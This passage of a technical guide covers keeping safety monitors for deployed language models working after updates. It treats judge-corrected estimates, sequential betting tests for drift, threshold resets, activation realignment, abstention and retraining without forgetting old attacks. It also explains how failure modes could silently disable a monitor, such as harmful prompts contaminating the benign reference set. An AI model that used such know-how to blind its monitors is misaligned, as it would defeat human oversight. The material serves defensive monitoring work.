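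### Combining machine judgements with human labels

A language model can judge far more prompts than people can read, but its mistakes easily outnumber the harmful prompts it is meant to find. GPT-5-Nano, the judge Sandoval and Topcu used, disagreed with human labels on 7% to 8% of items in two safety datasets. Ordinary traffic contains fewer borderline items, but if 0.03% of prompts were truly harmful, even a judge that wrongly flagged just 0.1% of benign prompts would overstate the harmful share about fourfold.

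Prediction-powered estimation corrects the judge with a small number of human labels. In the form that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives for yes-or-no verdicts,

estimate = judge's harmful share on many prompts − average of (judge − human) on the labelled prompts.

Suppose the judge labels 2.8% of the 200,000 prompts in the top band as harmful. Among the 2,000 that people have also labelled, the judge labels 56 as harmful and people label 45. The judge therefore overcounts by 11 in 2,000, or 0.55 percentage points. Subtracting this from 2.8% gives a corrected estimate of 2.25%, or 4,500 prompts.

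How much this helps depends on how common harm is compared with the judge's mistakes. The variance of the estimate is

p(1 − p)/N + [(1 − θ)f + θ(1 − r) − (θ − p)²]/n,

where θ is the true harmful share, p is the share the judge calls harmful, f and r are the judge's false-positive and true-positive rates, N is the number of machine judgements and n is the number of human labels. If f is 1% and r is 80% in the top band, the standard error is about a fifth lower than with human labels alone, so 2,000 labels do the work of about 3,000. In a random sample of all unflagged prompts, the same formula gives a much worse result. Even with f at only 0.1%, the correction nearly doubles the standard error, and the operator would do better to ignore the judge.

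Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, avoid this loss by multiplying the judge's verdicts by a weight η in both parts of the estimate. The weight that minimises the variance is

η = Cov(human, judge) / [(1 + n/N) Var(judge)].

A judge whose verdicts are uncorrelated with the human labels gets a weight of zero. For the random sample above, η is about 0.2 and the variance falls by about 15%. So a judge saves a useful number of labels near the threshold but very few where harm is rarest.

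In their experiment, adding machine labels also made the alarm come slightly earlier. They monitored a small language model that answered questions, with one human-labelled and 15 machine-labelled answers at each step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with the machine labels and step 530 without them. Better judges helped more. With adaptive weights, the average alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the judge and step 509 with a 3-billion-parameter judge.

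### When the judge changes

The correction works only if the machine judgements and the human comparison use the same version of the judge. Suppose the provider updates the judge, and its false-positive rate in the top band rises from 1% to 2%. The judge then labels about 3.75% of the prompts harmful. Subtracting the old correction of 0.55 points gives an estimate of 3.2%, or 6,400 missed prompts instead of 4,500, even though the monitor has not changed.

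Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, detects such changes with 200 stored items that people have scored. The current judge scores one of them again after every fifth live item. Because the items and their human scores stay fixed, any lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from the judge. When Li replaced one version of Gemini with another, the test detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on a second.

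A judge that becomes stricter is more confusing, because the monitored system appears to get worse. After Li gave the judge stricter scoring instructions, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in every run on the second. The method needs enough stored items to work. With 50 stored items, and one scored after every 20 live items, it attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. Li tested quality ratings, not safety verdicts. A safety team would also have to relabel the stored items whenever its policy changed.

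### Why daily checks cause false alarms

An ordinary 5% test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it runs. If an operator runs one on fresh data every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If the operator instead adds each day's labels to the old ones, the checks overlap and the chance rises more slowly, but it keeps rising as long as the checks continue. When Li repeated an ordinary test after every new observation, it raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% of those from the other.

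An operator who knows how many checks there will be can divide the permitted 5% false-alarm chance among them. For the labelled test set described earlier, checking ten harm categories after one update took about 230 harmful items per category. Checking them after each of 20 updates requires 200 tests, so each test is allowed a false-alarm chance of 0.025% and needs about 370 harmful items per category.

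Live monitoring has no fixed end, so it needs a test that stays valid however often someone checks the results. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents tests of this kind that raise an alarm when errors rise, but not in response to harmless changes in the data.

A test designed for repeated checks can be slow to raise an alarm. glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a statistics library, simulates an assistant that hallucinates in 28% of conversations, against a limit of 30%. People label 20 of 100 conversations each week. Computing a new confidence interval each week raised false alarms in four of 50 weeks, while the test designed for repeated checks raised none. In a second simulation, the hallucination rate began to climb after week 15, but the test didn't raise an alarm until week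 38, when the rate had reached about 55%. The test tracks the average since launch, so the low rates in the early weeks delayed the alarm. It was set to allow a 30% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter setting would have taken longer.

### A betting test

Another test that allows constant checking imagines a gambler who bets that the monitor makes more errors than it should. The gambler starts with wealth E₀ = 1. After each labelled item, the wealth becomes

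Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁[1 + λₜ(Mₜ − b)].

Mₜ is 1 if item t was an error and 0 otherwise. The allowance b is the highest acceptable error rate, and the stake λₜ lies between 0 and 1/b. The operator raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ, where δ is the permitted chance of ever raising a false alarm.

With an allowance of 10% and a stake of 3, an error multiplies the wealth by 1 + 3(0.9) = 3.7 and a correct verdict multiplies it by 1 − 3(0.1) = 0.7. With δ at 5%, the alarm level is 20.

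| Step | Verdict | Calculation | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 1 × 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 2 | Error | 0.70 × 3.7 | 2.59 |
| 3 | Error | 2.59 × 3.7 | 9.58 |
| 4 | Correct | 9.58 × 0.7 | 6.71 |
| 5 | Error | 6.71 × 3.7 | 24.8, alarm |

If the next item has probability p of being an error, the wealth is multiplied on average by 1 + λ(p − b), which is at most 1 whenever p is within the allowance. For example, when p is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3.7 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1. So as long as p stays within the allowance, average wealth never rises above its starting value of 1.

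Suppose many gamblers each stop as soon as they reach 20. Their average wealth is still at most 1. If a share P of them reach 20, those gamblers alone contribute at least 20P to the average, so P can't exceed 1/20. This result, called Ville's inequality, covers every step at once, so the operator can check as often as they like.

A badly chosen stake makes the test slow but doesn't cause extra false alarms. If the real error rate is 20%, a gambler who keeps staking 3 loses money in the long run, while one who stakes 1 reaches 20 after about 68 items.

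For missed harm, the test can count each harmful prompt in a sample from one score band as an error. If the harmful share of the top band doubles from 2.25% to 4.5% and the allowance is 3%, raising an alarm takes about 900 labels with the best stake. If the operator instead samples all unflagged prompts at random, and the harmful share doubles from 0.03% to 0.06% with an allowance of 0.04%, it takes about 69,000. Running a separate test in each of 500 cohorts, while keeping the overall chance of any false alarm at 5%, raises the alarm level from 20 to 10,000 and roughly triples the labels each cohort needs.

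### One test across many replacements

Dubey and Huo use one betting test however many times the model or threshold is replaced, although a replacement normally means a new error rate and a new test. Their system answers multiple-choice questions using retrieved documents and returns every option whose score passes a threshold. A miss is a returned set without the correct option.

Each configuration gets its own threshold and allowance, both set using freshly labelled questions. The threshold is chosen to target a 10% miss rate, and the allowance comes from the order-statistic bound. In Dubey and Huo's model-replacement test, the allowance is 17.5% with 100 questions. The gambler's wealth carries over from one configuration to the next. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δₑ + δ_cal, where 1/δₑ is the alarm level and δ_cal is the total chance that any allowance is too low.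 This guarantee holds however often the operator replaces the model, retriever, documents or threshold, provided they follow three rules. Dubey and Huo also calculated or simulated the effect of breaking each rule.

| Rule | Effect of breaking it |
|---|---|
| Choose the configuration, then draw fresh labelled questions for it | Picking the best of 100 candidates and setting its threshold on the same questions raises the miss rate from 10% to 15.9% |
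| Charge every attempt to set an allowance, even a discarded one, to a single error budget | If each of 100 replacements has its own 5% risk, the chance that at least one allowance is too low is 99.4% |
| Fix the threshold, allowance and bet before each question | Setting the allowance after seeing the outcome leads to false alarms in 15% of runs, against a budget of 5% |

An operator who doesn't know how many replacements there will be can give attempt r a share of 6δ_cal/(π²r²) from the budget δ_cal. These shares add up to δ_cal even if the attempts never end. The tenth attempt gets a hundredth of the first one's share, so it needs more labelled questions to get an equally tight allowance.

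In the main experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with ten options per question. After 500 questions, most runs switched to a single subject. A separate audit classified the switch as harmful if the miss rate on that subject exceeded the allowance. With a total false-alarm budget of 5%, the test raised an alarm in all 210 runs with a harmful switch, 86% of them by question 1,500 and the rest by question 5,000. It raised none in the 192 runs with a harmless switch or the 30 runs with no switch. Dubey and Huo set aside another 18 runs because the audit could not classify them.

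The separation is impressive, but the evaluation was fairly easy. The 210 runs came from 35 combinations of subject and data split, each repeated six times, and some of the changes were huge, with an average miss rate of 48% on philosophy questions. Before the switch, the system returned an average of 8.6 of the ten options, so its answers were not very useful. In simulations with an allowance of 10%, the test detected a rise to 14.6% in 99% of runs but a rise to 12.3% in only 60%.

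Dubey and Huo also replaced the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a 0.5-billion-parameter one. The miss rate was 0.089 when they set the new model's threshold with its own scores on fresh questions, and 0.154 when they used the old model's scores. The target was 0.10. Neither case raised an alarm, because both rates were below the allowance of 0.175. Fresh labels at each replacement therefore prevented a problem that the alarm would not have caught. Dubey and Huo never replaced the retriever or the documents in their experiments, so the proof is the only evidence for those changes.

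### Using the test on a safety monitor

Dubey and Huo's guarantee covers questions with a finite list of answers and requires a confirmed correct answer for every question the gambler bets on. Applying it to safety monitors is an inference, but the mathematics of the bet requires only a yes-or-no error and a valid allowance, which an audit of unflagged prompts could supply. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), the closest existing safety work, uses a related test on a much smaller scale, to decide at each step whether a single model output is going wrong.

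The step most likely to go wrong is choosing which prompts to label. The operator has to choose them without knowing which are errors. Labelling prompts because users complained about them would fill the sample with errors and set off the alarm even if the monitor had not changed. For a fixed configuration, late labels are acceptable if the delay doesn't depend on the result, but difficult cases often take reviewers longer. During a staged rollout, each prompt has to count against the allowance of the configuration that handled it.

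Bursts of similar prompts can also violate the betting test's assumption that the next item's chance of being an error stays within the allowance whatever came before. If one person sends 20 similar attacks and the audit draws them in a row, a miss on the first makes a miss on the second very likely. Drawing at most one prompt per device reduces the problem.

A single test for all kinds of harm may also miss a failure that affects only one kind. Li found that a test pooled over all topics never detected a drop in quality confined to one topic, while separate tests with the same labelling budget did. Separate tests for ten harm categories would have to share the false-alarm budget, which would raise each test's alarm threshold from 20 to 200.

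Real data can break a test's assumptions in unexpected ways. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), a related family of tests raised alarms in all 135 runs on real forecasting data, at every threshold tried. The paper recommends running the finished test on clean data and reporting how often it raises an alarm. A fleet operator can do this with audits from a period when the monitor was known to work, before letting an alarm trigger the withdrawal of an update.

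## Repairing a drifted monitor without retraining it

An operator who has confirmed drift can often repair the monitor without retraining it. The easiest repair is to adjust the threshold. Other repairs convert the new model's activations into a form the old probe can use, withhold uncertain verdicts, or reverse verdicts that are probably wrong.

### Re-setting the threshold

If an update has shifted the scores without changing their ranking, the operator can keep the probe and reset only the threshold. The operator runs the stored benign prompts through the new configuration and picks the lowest threshold that at most 1% of their scores reach, as before release. Running 1,000 prompts at one second each takes about 17 minutes and requires no labeling.

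Shire and Kim tested this on nine combinations of update and dataset. With 1,000 stored prompts, the false-positive rate, averaged over 200 random splits, returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. A single re-set still has the sampling error calculated earlier, so a 1% target can produce a true rate from about 0.5% to 1.7%.

The reset restores the false-positive rate but may not restore detection. The worst update was from a base Mistral model to its chat version, and the table applies the results for that update to the example fleet.

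| | Before the update | After it, old threshold | After it, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1.01% | 15.12% | about 1% |
| True-positive rate | 39.6% | 79.1% | 35.1% |
| False flags a day | 202,000 | 3,021,000 | 200,000 |
| Harmful prompts caught a day | 7,920 | 15,820 | 7,020 |

Detection is slightly lower than before the update because the probe's ranking also got slightly worse. On a second dataset, the same update followed by a new threshold lowered detection from 71.3% to 62.6%. In the other seven combinations, detection stayed close to its original level or rose. The update had not made the monitor fail open in any of the nine combinations, so the test doesn't cover the case where the new threshold has to be lower.

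A new threshold helps less when an update has damaged the ranking. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, fine-tuning had weakened the backbone's safety training. Re-setting a frozen probe's threshold on 100 benign prompts raised its mean balanced accuracy from 0.602 to 0.713. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of harmful and benign prompts that the probe classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. Because accuracy may still be low after a re-set, the operator has to run the labelled test set again each time.

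When several decisions use the same score, the operator has to reset several thresholds. In *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, Berlin (2026) converts raw scores to a fixed scale on which 0.3 always corresponds to a false-positive rate of 1%, 0.5 to 0.1% and 0.7 to 0.01%. Each release comes with a new conversion file of under 200 KB, so the thresholds in the app never change.

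Strict targets again need more benign examples. Berlin recommends 64,000 to meet a 0.1% target to within 25%. In a test on card payments, the scale was fitted on 59,706 legitimate payments, and the 1% and 0.1% settings then flagged 1.02% and 0.10% of new legitimate payments. The test covered only one version of one fraud detector. A detector that misses almost all fraud could meet these targets just as well, so detection has to be checked separately here too.

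### Protecting the reference prompts

The re-set relies on every reference prompt being benign. Suppose a share ρ of the reference set consists of harmful prompts that score above all the benign ones. The threshold allows a share α of the set to reach it, and the harmful prompts use up part of that allowance. The false-positive rate on benign prompts is then about

f = (α − ρ)/(1 − ρ).

When the target false-positive rate is 1%, 0.5% contamination halves the actual rate. At 1% contamination, harmful prompts fill the 1% allowed above the threshold, so the threshold is higher than the scores of every benign prompt in the set and nearly every harmful prompt in the traffic. In Shire and Kim's tests at that level, the re-set monitor flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. On the example fleet, that would be 120 to 340 of the 20,000 harmful prompts a day. False flags would also almost disappear,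 so an operator who had been trying to reduce them might think the repair had worked.

The stricter the target, the less contamination it takes to disable the monitor. At a target of 0.1%, contamination of 0.1% is enough, and 0.1% of the example fleet's ordinary traffic is harmful. An operator who built the reference set from unchecked traffic could therefore disable the monitor without any attacker.

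The reference set therefore needs the same protection as the monitor's weights. Few people should be able to change it, and no live prompt should enter it automatically. Before accepting a new threshold, someone should read the highest-scoring prompts in the set. Reading the top 100 of 5,000 takes less than two hours at a minute each. Running the labelled test set would also expose the problem, because a fall in detection from 70% to 2% is obvious even if the test set has only 50 harmful prompts.

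The prompts used to reset the threshold also have to resemble the ones used to set it originally. Shire and Kim cite the anonymous submission *The Base Case*, which found that resetting the threshold on benign prompts from a different population left the false-positive rate off target.

### Re-setting from live traffic

An operator without a stored reference set might use live traffic instead. In quantile transfer, the operator finds the old threshold's rank among the scores of recent prompts, then sets the new threshold at the same rank among scores after the update. If the share of harmful prompts stays the same, this works almost as well as using benign prompts. Shire and Kim measured false-positive rates of 0.98 to 1.09 times the target.

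Quantile transfer, which sets the new threshold to flag the same share of prompts as before the update, fails if the harmful share rises. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are harmful before the update. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate and a 70% true-positive rate flags about 10 benign prompts and 7 harmful ones, so its threshold is the 17th-highest score. After the update, an attack raises the number of harmful prompts to 50 of 1,000. With the correct threshold, the monitor would flag about 45 prompts, 35 of them harmful. Quantile transfer still flags only 17, so its threshold is too high. Even if all 17 were harmful, the monitor would catch only 34% of the harmful prompts.

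In general, if π is the old harmful share, π′ the new one, and r and f the original true-positive and false-positive rates, the new true-positive rate can't exceed

[πr + (1 − π)f]/π′.

The measured losses come close to this limit. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%, detection on WildGuardMix fell from about 70% before the update to 31% or 32%. On Aegis 2.0, it fell from about 40% to between 20% and 23%. With a harmful share of 25%, the monitors caught no more than 7% of harmful prompts on either dataset.

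How much this matters for a fleet depends on its target rate. Suppose the example fleet's harmful share rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. With a 1% target, harmful prompts are still a small part of the flags, and detection would fall only from 70% to about 66% if scores are normally distributed with equal spread. With a 0.1% target, detection would fall from 50% to at most 30%, according to the formula.

The operator can keep the harmful share the same on both sides of the comparison by scoring one fixed sample of traffic with both the old and the new backbone. For models that run on phones, some phones would have to hold both for a while. Attackers can still influence the sample, because anyone who can send prompts can get their prompts into it.

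### Translating activations for an old probe

When an update damages a probe's ranking, changing the threshold cannot restore it, but the operator may be able to correct the activations before they reach the probe. The simplest correction is restandardisation. A probe subtracts an average from each coordinate of the activations and divides by a standard deviation, both calculated from its training prompts. The operator recalculates these constants with the new backbone and keeps the probe's weights and threshold.

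The prompts used to recalculate the average activation must have the same mix of harmful and benign items as the original training set. Shire and Kim trained their probes on equal numbers of each, so the average lay midway between typical harmful and typical benign activations. Suppose benign prompts score −3 on average with that midpoint and harmful ones score 3. If the operator recalculates the average from live traffic, which is almost all benign, benign prompts will score about 0, and many more of them will reach the threshold.

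In the experiments, restandardising on traffic with 1% harmful prompts raised the false positive rate to 5 to 10 times the target on Aegis 2.0 and to more than 20 times the target on WildGuardMix. In eight of nine cases, this was worse than doing nothing. Restandardising on the original balanced training prompts gave a rate between 1.01 and 1.71 times the target.

Realignment corrects more than the averages. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through both backbones and fits a map from the new activations to the old ones. In its basic form, the map consists of a matrix A and a vector c that minimise

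Σᵢ ‖h_old(xᵢ) − A·h_new(xᵢ) − c‖².

Here h_old(xᵢ) and h_new(xᵢ) are the two backbones' activations for prompt xᵢ. If an update had rotated all activations by 30 degrees, A would rotate them back. Two common versions are a ridge map, which penalizes large entries in A, and a Procrustes map, which allows only rotations and reflections.

Phones don't have to store the matrix. With the standardisation constants absorbed into w and b, the old probe's score on the translated activations is

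w·(A·h_new + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h_new + (w·c + b).

The repaired monitor is an ordinary linear probe with new weights. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, the operator sends each device 4,097 numbers, or about 8 KB. The operator doesn't have to keep the old backbone, as long as someone stored its activations for the reference prompts at release. For 5,000 prompts, these take about 41 MB.

Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and training run. Of these, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them without labels. The AUROC of the personal-data probes had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Both random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched prompts made the probes worse, so the improvement came from the correspondence between old and new activations.

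Shire and Kim got a less encouraging result when they applied both kinds of map to 27 updates and left the probe and threshold unchanged. The false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with the ridge map and in 13 with the Procrustes map.

The two studies defined success differently. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained at least half its lost AUROC or ended above 0.70. Shire and Kim measured the false-positive rate at the old threshold. Their realigned probes also kept a good AUROC, but these probes had not been stale before realignment. Both results can be true. If realignment restores the order of the scores but leaves benign scores half a standard deviation too high, AUROC can recover fully while a 1% false-positive rate rises to 3.4%.

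The operator should therefore realign first and then reset the threshold using the realigned scores. Duan's experiment had no realignment failures but covered only two models, so realignment may fail more often than that result suggests. *Fighting the Drift*, the other anonymous submission that Shire and Kim describe, found that realignment closed much of the gap between a drifted probe and a newly trained one but sometimes made a probe worse.

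### Withholding uncertain verdicts

While the operator waits for labels, the monitor can withhold its least certain verdicts and pass those prompts to a second monitor or a person. Conformal prediction is a standard way to choose them. Leong's version starts with 300 labelled items. For each item, it calculates

error = 1 − the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.

It then finds the value q that about 90% of these errors don't exceed. For a new prompt, it keeps every label whose error would be at most q. Suppose q is 0.6. If the classifier gives a prompt a 95% chance of being harmful, the errors are 0.05 for "harmful" and 0.95 for "safe", so the monitor keeps only "harmful" and returns it. If the chance is 50%, both errors are 0.5, so the monitor keeps both labels and abstains.

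As long as new prompts resemble the labelled ones, the remaining labels include the correct one at least 90% of the time. This share, called coverage, is an average over all prompts, so it guarantees little about rare harm. On the example fleet, a monitor that labelled every prompt safe would have 99.9% coverage.

The guarantee also no longer holds when traffic drifts. The usual correction gives more weight to old items that resemble the new traffic. Leong trained a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones by their internal representations. If this classifier gives an old item probability p of being new, the item's weight is p/(1 − p), kept between 0.1 and 10. An old item with a probability of 0.8 therefore gets a weight of 4.

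For three of the four safety classifiers, the second classifier separated old inputs from new ones perfectly. It gave every old item almost no chance of being new, so all the weights fell to the lower limit of 0.1. Equal weights have the same effect as no weights, apart from a small side effect of the formula, so the correction did almost nothing. The failure was easy to miss because the usual check on such weights, the effective sample size (Σw)²/Σw², reached its maximum of 300, which normally means that all the items are contributing.

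Part of the cause is that the representations had many coordinates, between 768 and 4,096. A linear classifier can almost always separate 500 points in 768 dimensions perfectly, even if their labels are random. Leong checked this by randomly splitting unshifted data from one of the three classifiers into "old" and "new". The second classifier got 94% of its training items right but did no better than chance on other items. The number of coordinates can't be the whole explanation, because the one safety classifier that escaped the collapse also has 768 coordinates.

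These weights can fail even when the classifier doesn't perfectly separate old data from new. When p is close to 1, a small error in it changes the weight a lot. For example, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the weight from 99 to 999. *KMM-CP* (2026) proves that a classifier with arbitrarily small errors can still produce very bad weights where old and new data barely overlap. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that errors in the estimated weights void the coverage guarantee.

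As a partial remedy, Leong compressed the representations to 32 coordinates with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. On real jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The remedy was sensitive to the number of coordinates, since ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again at 64 and both classifiers' weights collapsed at 128. Leong did not measure the recovery on other kinds of shift.

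These figures also leave out how often the monitors abstained, which Leong did not measure. A monitor that always keeps both labels has 100% coverage but never returns a verdict. If 10% of the example fleet's prompts went to a second monitor, it would receive 2 million a day. The experiment also can't separate drift in the inputs from a change in the harmful share, because all the labelled items were benign and all the new ones were harmful. For now, abstention is better suited to a short investigation than to a lasting repair.

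### Reversing wrong verdicts

The probes that Sandoval and Topcu use to detect drift can also correct a safety classifier's verdicts. When the estimated probability that a verdict is right falls below 0.5, the system reverses it, from pass to block or from block to pass. This correction is a wrapper around the classifier and doesn't change its weights. The operator needs access to the classifier's activations and enough labelled examples to train the probes.

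Across three classifiers and two datasets, the wrapper caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items the classifier had missed. For Llama Guard 3 on WildGuardMix, it caught 35% of them and reduced wrongful blocks from 4.1% to 2.6% of safe items. But the labels again came from a judge model. The share of correct verdicts rose from 92.3% to 94.3% when measured against the judge's labels but fell from 95.0% to 94.6% when measured against human labels, so some of the apparent gain came from copying the judge's mistakes.

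The wrapper can also adapt to a change of policy. Sandoval and Topcu added a rule against agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if the reply itself contains nothing harmful. Two of the classifiers had not been trained on this rule and detected violations of it at a rate about 12 points lower than for their usual rules. On one dataset, the wrapper brought detection of these violations to within 1.8 points of the classifiers' original level on the usual rules, but a gap remained on the other dataset.

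For drift, they built a maintenance loop that tries to repair the wrapper before anyone fine-tunes the classifier:

1. When an alarm goes off, the operator records how common the new kind of traffic has become.
2. The operator labels 300 items with that mix of traffic and uses them to refit the probes.
3. The refitted wrapper is ready for use if it passes a test on 300 other labelled items. It passes if it catches at most 5 percentage points fewer harmful items than before the drift and blocks at most 5 points more safe ones.
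4. If it fails, the operator labels another 300 items and tries again, up to four attempts in total.
5. If all four attempts fail, the operator fine-tunes the classifier.

The loop ran on 100 simulated episodes of drift, ten repetitions for each of ten new categories of harm. It repaired 79 without fine-tuning, 64 of them on the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600, or ten hours of work at one minute per label. When the loop could use all the available data, up to 3,720 labels, it repaired 87.

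"Repaired" means only that the wrapper passed the test. In 35 of the 79 episodes, the accepted refit caught no more harmful items than the wrapper it replaced, and the median improvement was 1.4 points. The measured detection rates had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, so chance could decide whether a refit passed. Sandoval and Topcu tried the fine-tuning step once, on an episode that no refit had repaired. On a larger test set, refitted probes passed without fine-tuning, so the 21 classifiers that refitting failed to repair may not all have needed new weights.

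The allowance for wrongful blocks is also far too high for a large fleet. An increase of 5 percentage points would add about a million false flags a day on the example fleet. The largest actual increase, 0.89 points, would still add about 178,000. A fleet operator would need a stricter limit and many more benign items in the test.

### Choosing a repair

The table is for operators who have already re-scored the stored prompts and, where possible, labelled a sample of live traffic. They also need to rerun the benign reference set and the labelled test set on every repair before sending it to devices.

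| Symptom | First repair | Next step if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate on stored prompts has changed, but AUROC is steady | Re-set the threshold on the stored benign prompts | If detection is still too low, realign or train a new probe |
| A probe's AUROC has fallen after a backbone update | Realign the activations, then re-set the threshold | Train a new probe on the new activations |
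| Stored prompts score as before, but a new harmless use causes false flags | Add checked examples of that use to the reference set and re-set the threshold | If detection falls too far, retrain with those examples |
| Stored prompts score as before, but labels reveal a new kind of missed harm | Fit or refit a wrapper with several hundred labels | Retrain on the new harm |
| Detection has fallen in one harm category, but the overall false-positive rate is steady | Fit or refit a wrapper with labels from that category | Withdraw the update that caused the fall, or retrain |
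| The policy has changed | Edit a judge's instructions; for other classifiers, relabel the test set and fit a wrapper | Retrain under the new policy |
| Precision has changed, but both error rates are steady | Leave the monitor alone, because the harmful share has changed | If reviewers can't keep up, choose a different target rate |
| Scores are missing or invalid | Raise the token cap or time limit, or use another monitor | Install a faster monitor on the affected devices |
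| An alarm has gone off and nobody knows why | Send uncertain prompts to a second monitor while people label a sample | Use the labels to find the matching row |

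## Retraining the monitor without forgetting old attacks

When no simpler repair restores detection, the operator has to retrain the monitor on examples of what it now misses. Training on those examples alone can erase its ability to detect older attacks. The loss may go unnoticed for months, because it matters only when someone uses an old attack again. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) found this pattern in a detector for attacks on communication networks. The detector got better at new attacks as it kept learning, but it did badly when an earlier attack returned, regardless of how long ago it had last encountered it.

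### How new examples erase old skills

Training changes a model's weights in small steps that reduce the loss, a measure of error on the current examples. If those examples include no old attacks, the loss does not penalise steps that make the monitor worse at detecting them.

A linear classifier shows the arithmetic. Suppose it scores a prompt x as w·x and converts the score into a probability p that the prompt is harmful. One training step on a new prompt, with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for benign), changes the score of an old attack by

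−η(p − y)(x_new·x_old),

where η is the step size. The dot product x_new·x_old is large when the two prompts have many features in common.

Suppose the operator wants to stop the monitor from flagging harmless role-play. A benign role-play prompt has label y = 0, and the monitor gives it p = 0.8. If the learning rate η is 0.1 and the prompt's dot product with an old role-play attack is 2, one training step on the prompt lowers the attack's score by 0.16. Later steps are smaller because p falls, but a few dozen can still push the attack's score below the threshold.

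In large networks, a training step on new data tends to raise the loss on old data when the gradients for the two point in opposing directions. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared these gradients in language models and found that they conflicted on 50% to 75% of the weights. Updates to those weights raised the loss on old data more than updates to the rest lowered it.

Some apparent forgetting is reversible. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught language models new facts and distinguished a shared shift that blocks access to many old facts at once from a slower erosion of individual facts. Removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts in a pretrained model. They did not study monitors, but the distinction suggests a quick check. If a retrained monitor misses old attacks but still ranks them above benign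 prompts, changing the threshold may be enough to detect them again.

### Measuring what the monitor has lost

To measure forgetting, the operator tests the monitor on every attack family after each round of training. Rᵢ,ⱼ is the share of attacks in family j that the monitor catches after training on family i. In this made-up example, the operator trains on three families in turn.

| After training on | Role-play attacks | Encoded attacks | Attacks inside code |
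|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.95 | | |
| Encoded text | 0.88 | 0.94 | |
| Code | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

An operator who tests only the newest family sees 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, and concludes that all is well. Backward transfer, a measure from *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017), compares the final result on each earlier family with the result just after the monitor learned it:

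BWT = [1/(T − 1)] Σ (from j = 1 to T − 1) (R_T,ⱼ − Rⱼ,ⱼ).

T is the number of families. Here the changes are 0.70 − 0.95 = −0.25 and 0.91 − 0.94 = −0.03, so backward transfer is −0.14. If the example fleet's 20,000 daily harmful prompts came equally from the three families, the monitor would miss about 2,870 a day, compared with 1,000 if it had kept the detection rate it first reached for each family.

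The forgetting measure in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) uses the best earlier result instead:

F = [1/(T − 1)] Σ (from j = 1 to T − 1) (max over i < T of Rᵢ,ⱼ − R_T,ⱼ).

In the table, F is 0.14. If training on encoded text had raised role-play detection to 0.97, F would be 0.15, because detection would have fallen from a higher peak, but backward transfer would still be −0.14.

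Both measures need a fixed false-positive rate, since a monitor that learns to flag everything never forgets an attack. They also give a perfect score of zero to a monitor that never learns anything. In *COPA*, Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026) trained a language model, with no separate monitor, to resist nine kinds of prompt injection in turn. Rehearsing stored examples at random gave a backward transfer of +0.003, but 16.3% of attacks still succeeded. Rehearsing mainly the examples the model handled worst raised backward transfer to +0.028 and reduced the share of successful attacks to 3.5%.

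### Four ways to protect old skills

Replay mixes stored old examples into the new training data, so that the loss includes them:

L = L_new + λL_old.

The weight λ sets how much the old examples count. Storing a small number of them helps but may not be enough. In *A Unified and General Framework for Continual Learning* (2024), plain fine-tuning on a series of image classes gave a backward transfer of −96 points, and replaying 500 stored images improved it to −45. Those networks had to learn new classes at each stage, which is harder than the monitor's task of sorting new prompts into the same two classes.

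Ming and colleagues use the most extreme form of replay. For every new threat, they discard the old weights and retrain Sangfor's 1.7-billion-parameter guard from its base model on all the examples kept so far. From their published scores after each of six rounds, we can calculate a backward transfer of −0.25 and forgetting of 0.49 on the 0-to-100 F1 scale, so the guard's performance on earlier threats barely fell. Training took about six hours per round on eight data-centre GPUs, and the training set grows with every threat.

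A penalty on changes to important weights needs no old examples during training. A common version is

L = L_new + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it. The penalty for changing a weight grows with Fᵢ, so a weight with an Fᵢ near zero can change freely. The estimate holds only for small changes from the old weights, so it becomes less reliable as training continues. On image tasks, *Gradient Episodic Memory* did considerably better than this kind of penalty, but it had to recompute the gradients of old tasks at every step.

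Removing a LoRA adapter restores the old monitor exactly. But while the adapter is active, it also affects the scores of old attacks, so freezing the original weights does not by itself prevent forgetting.

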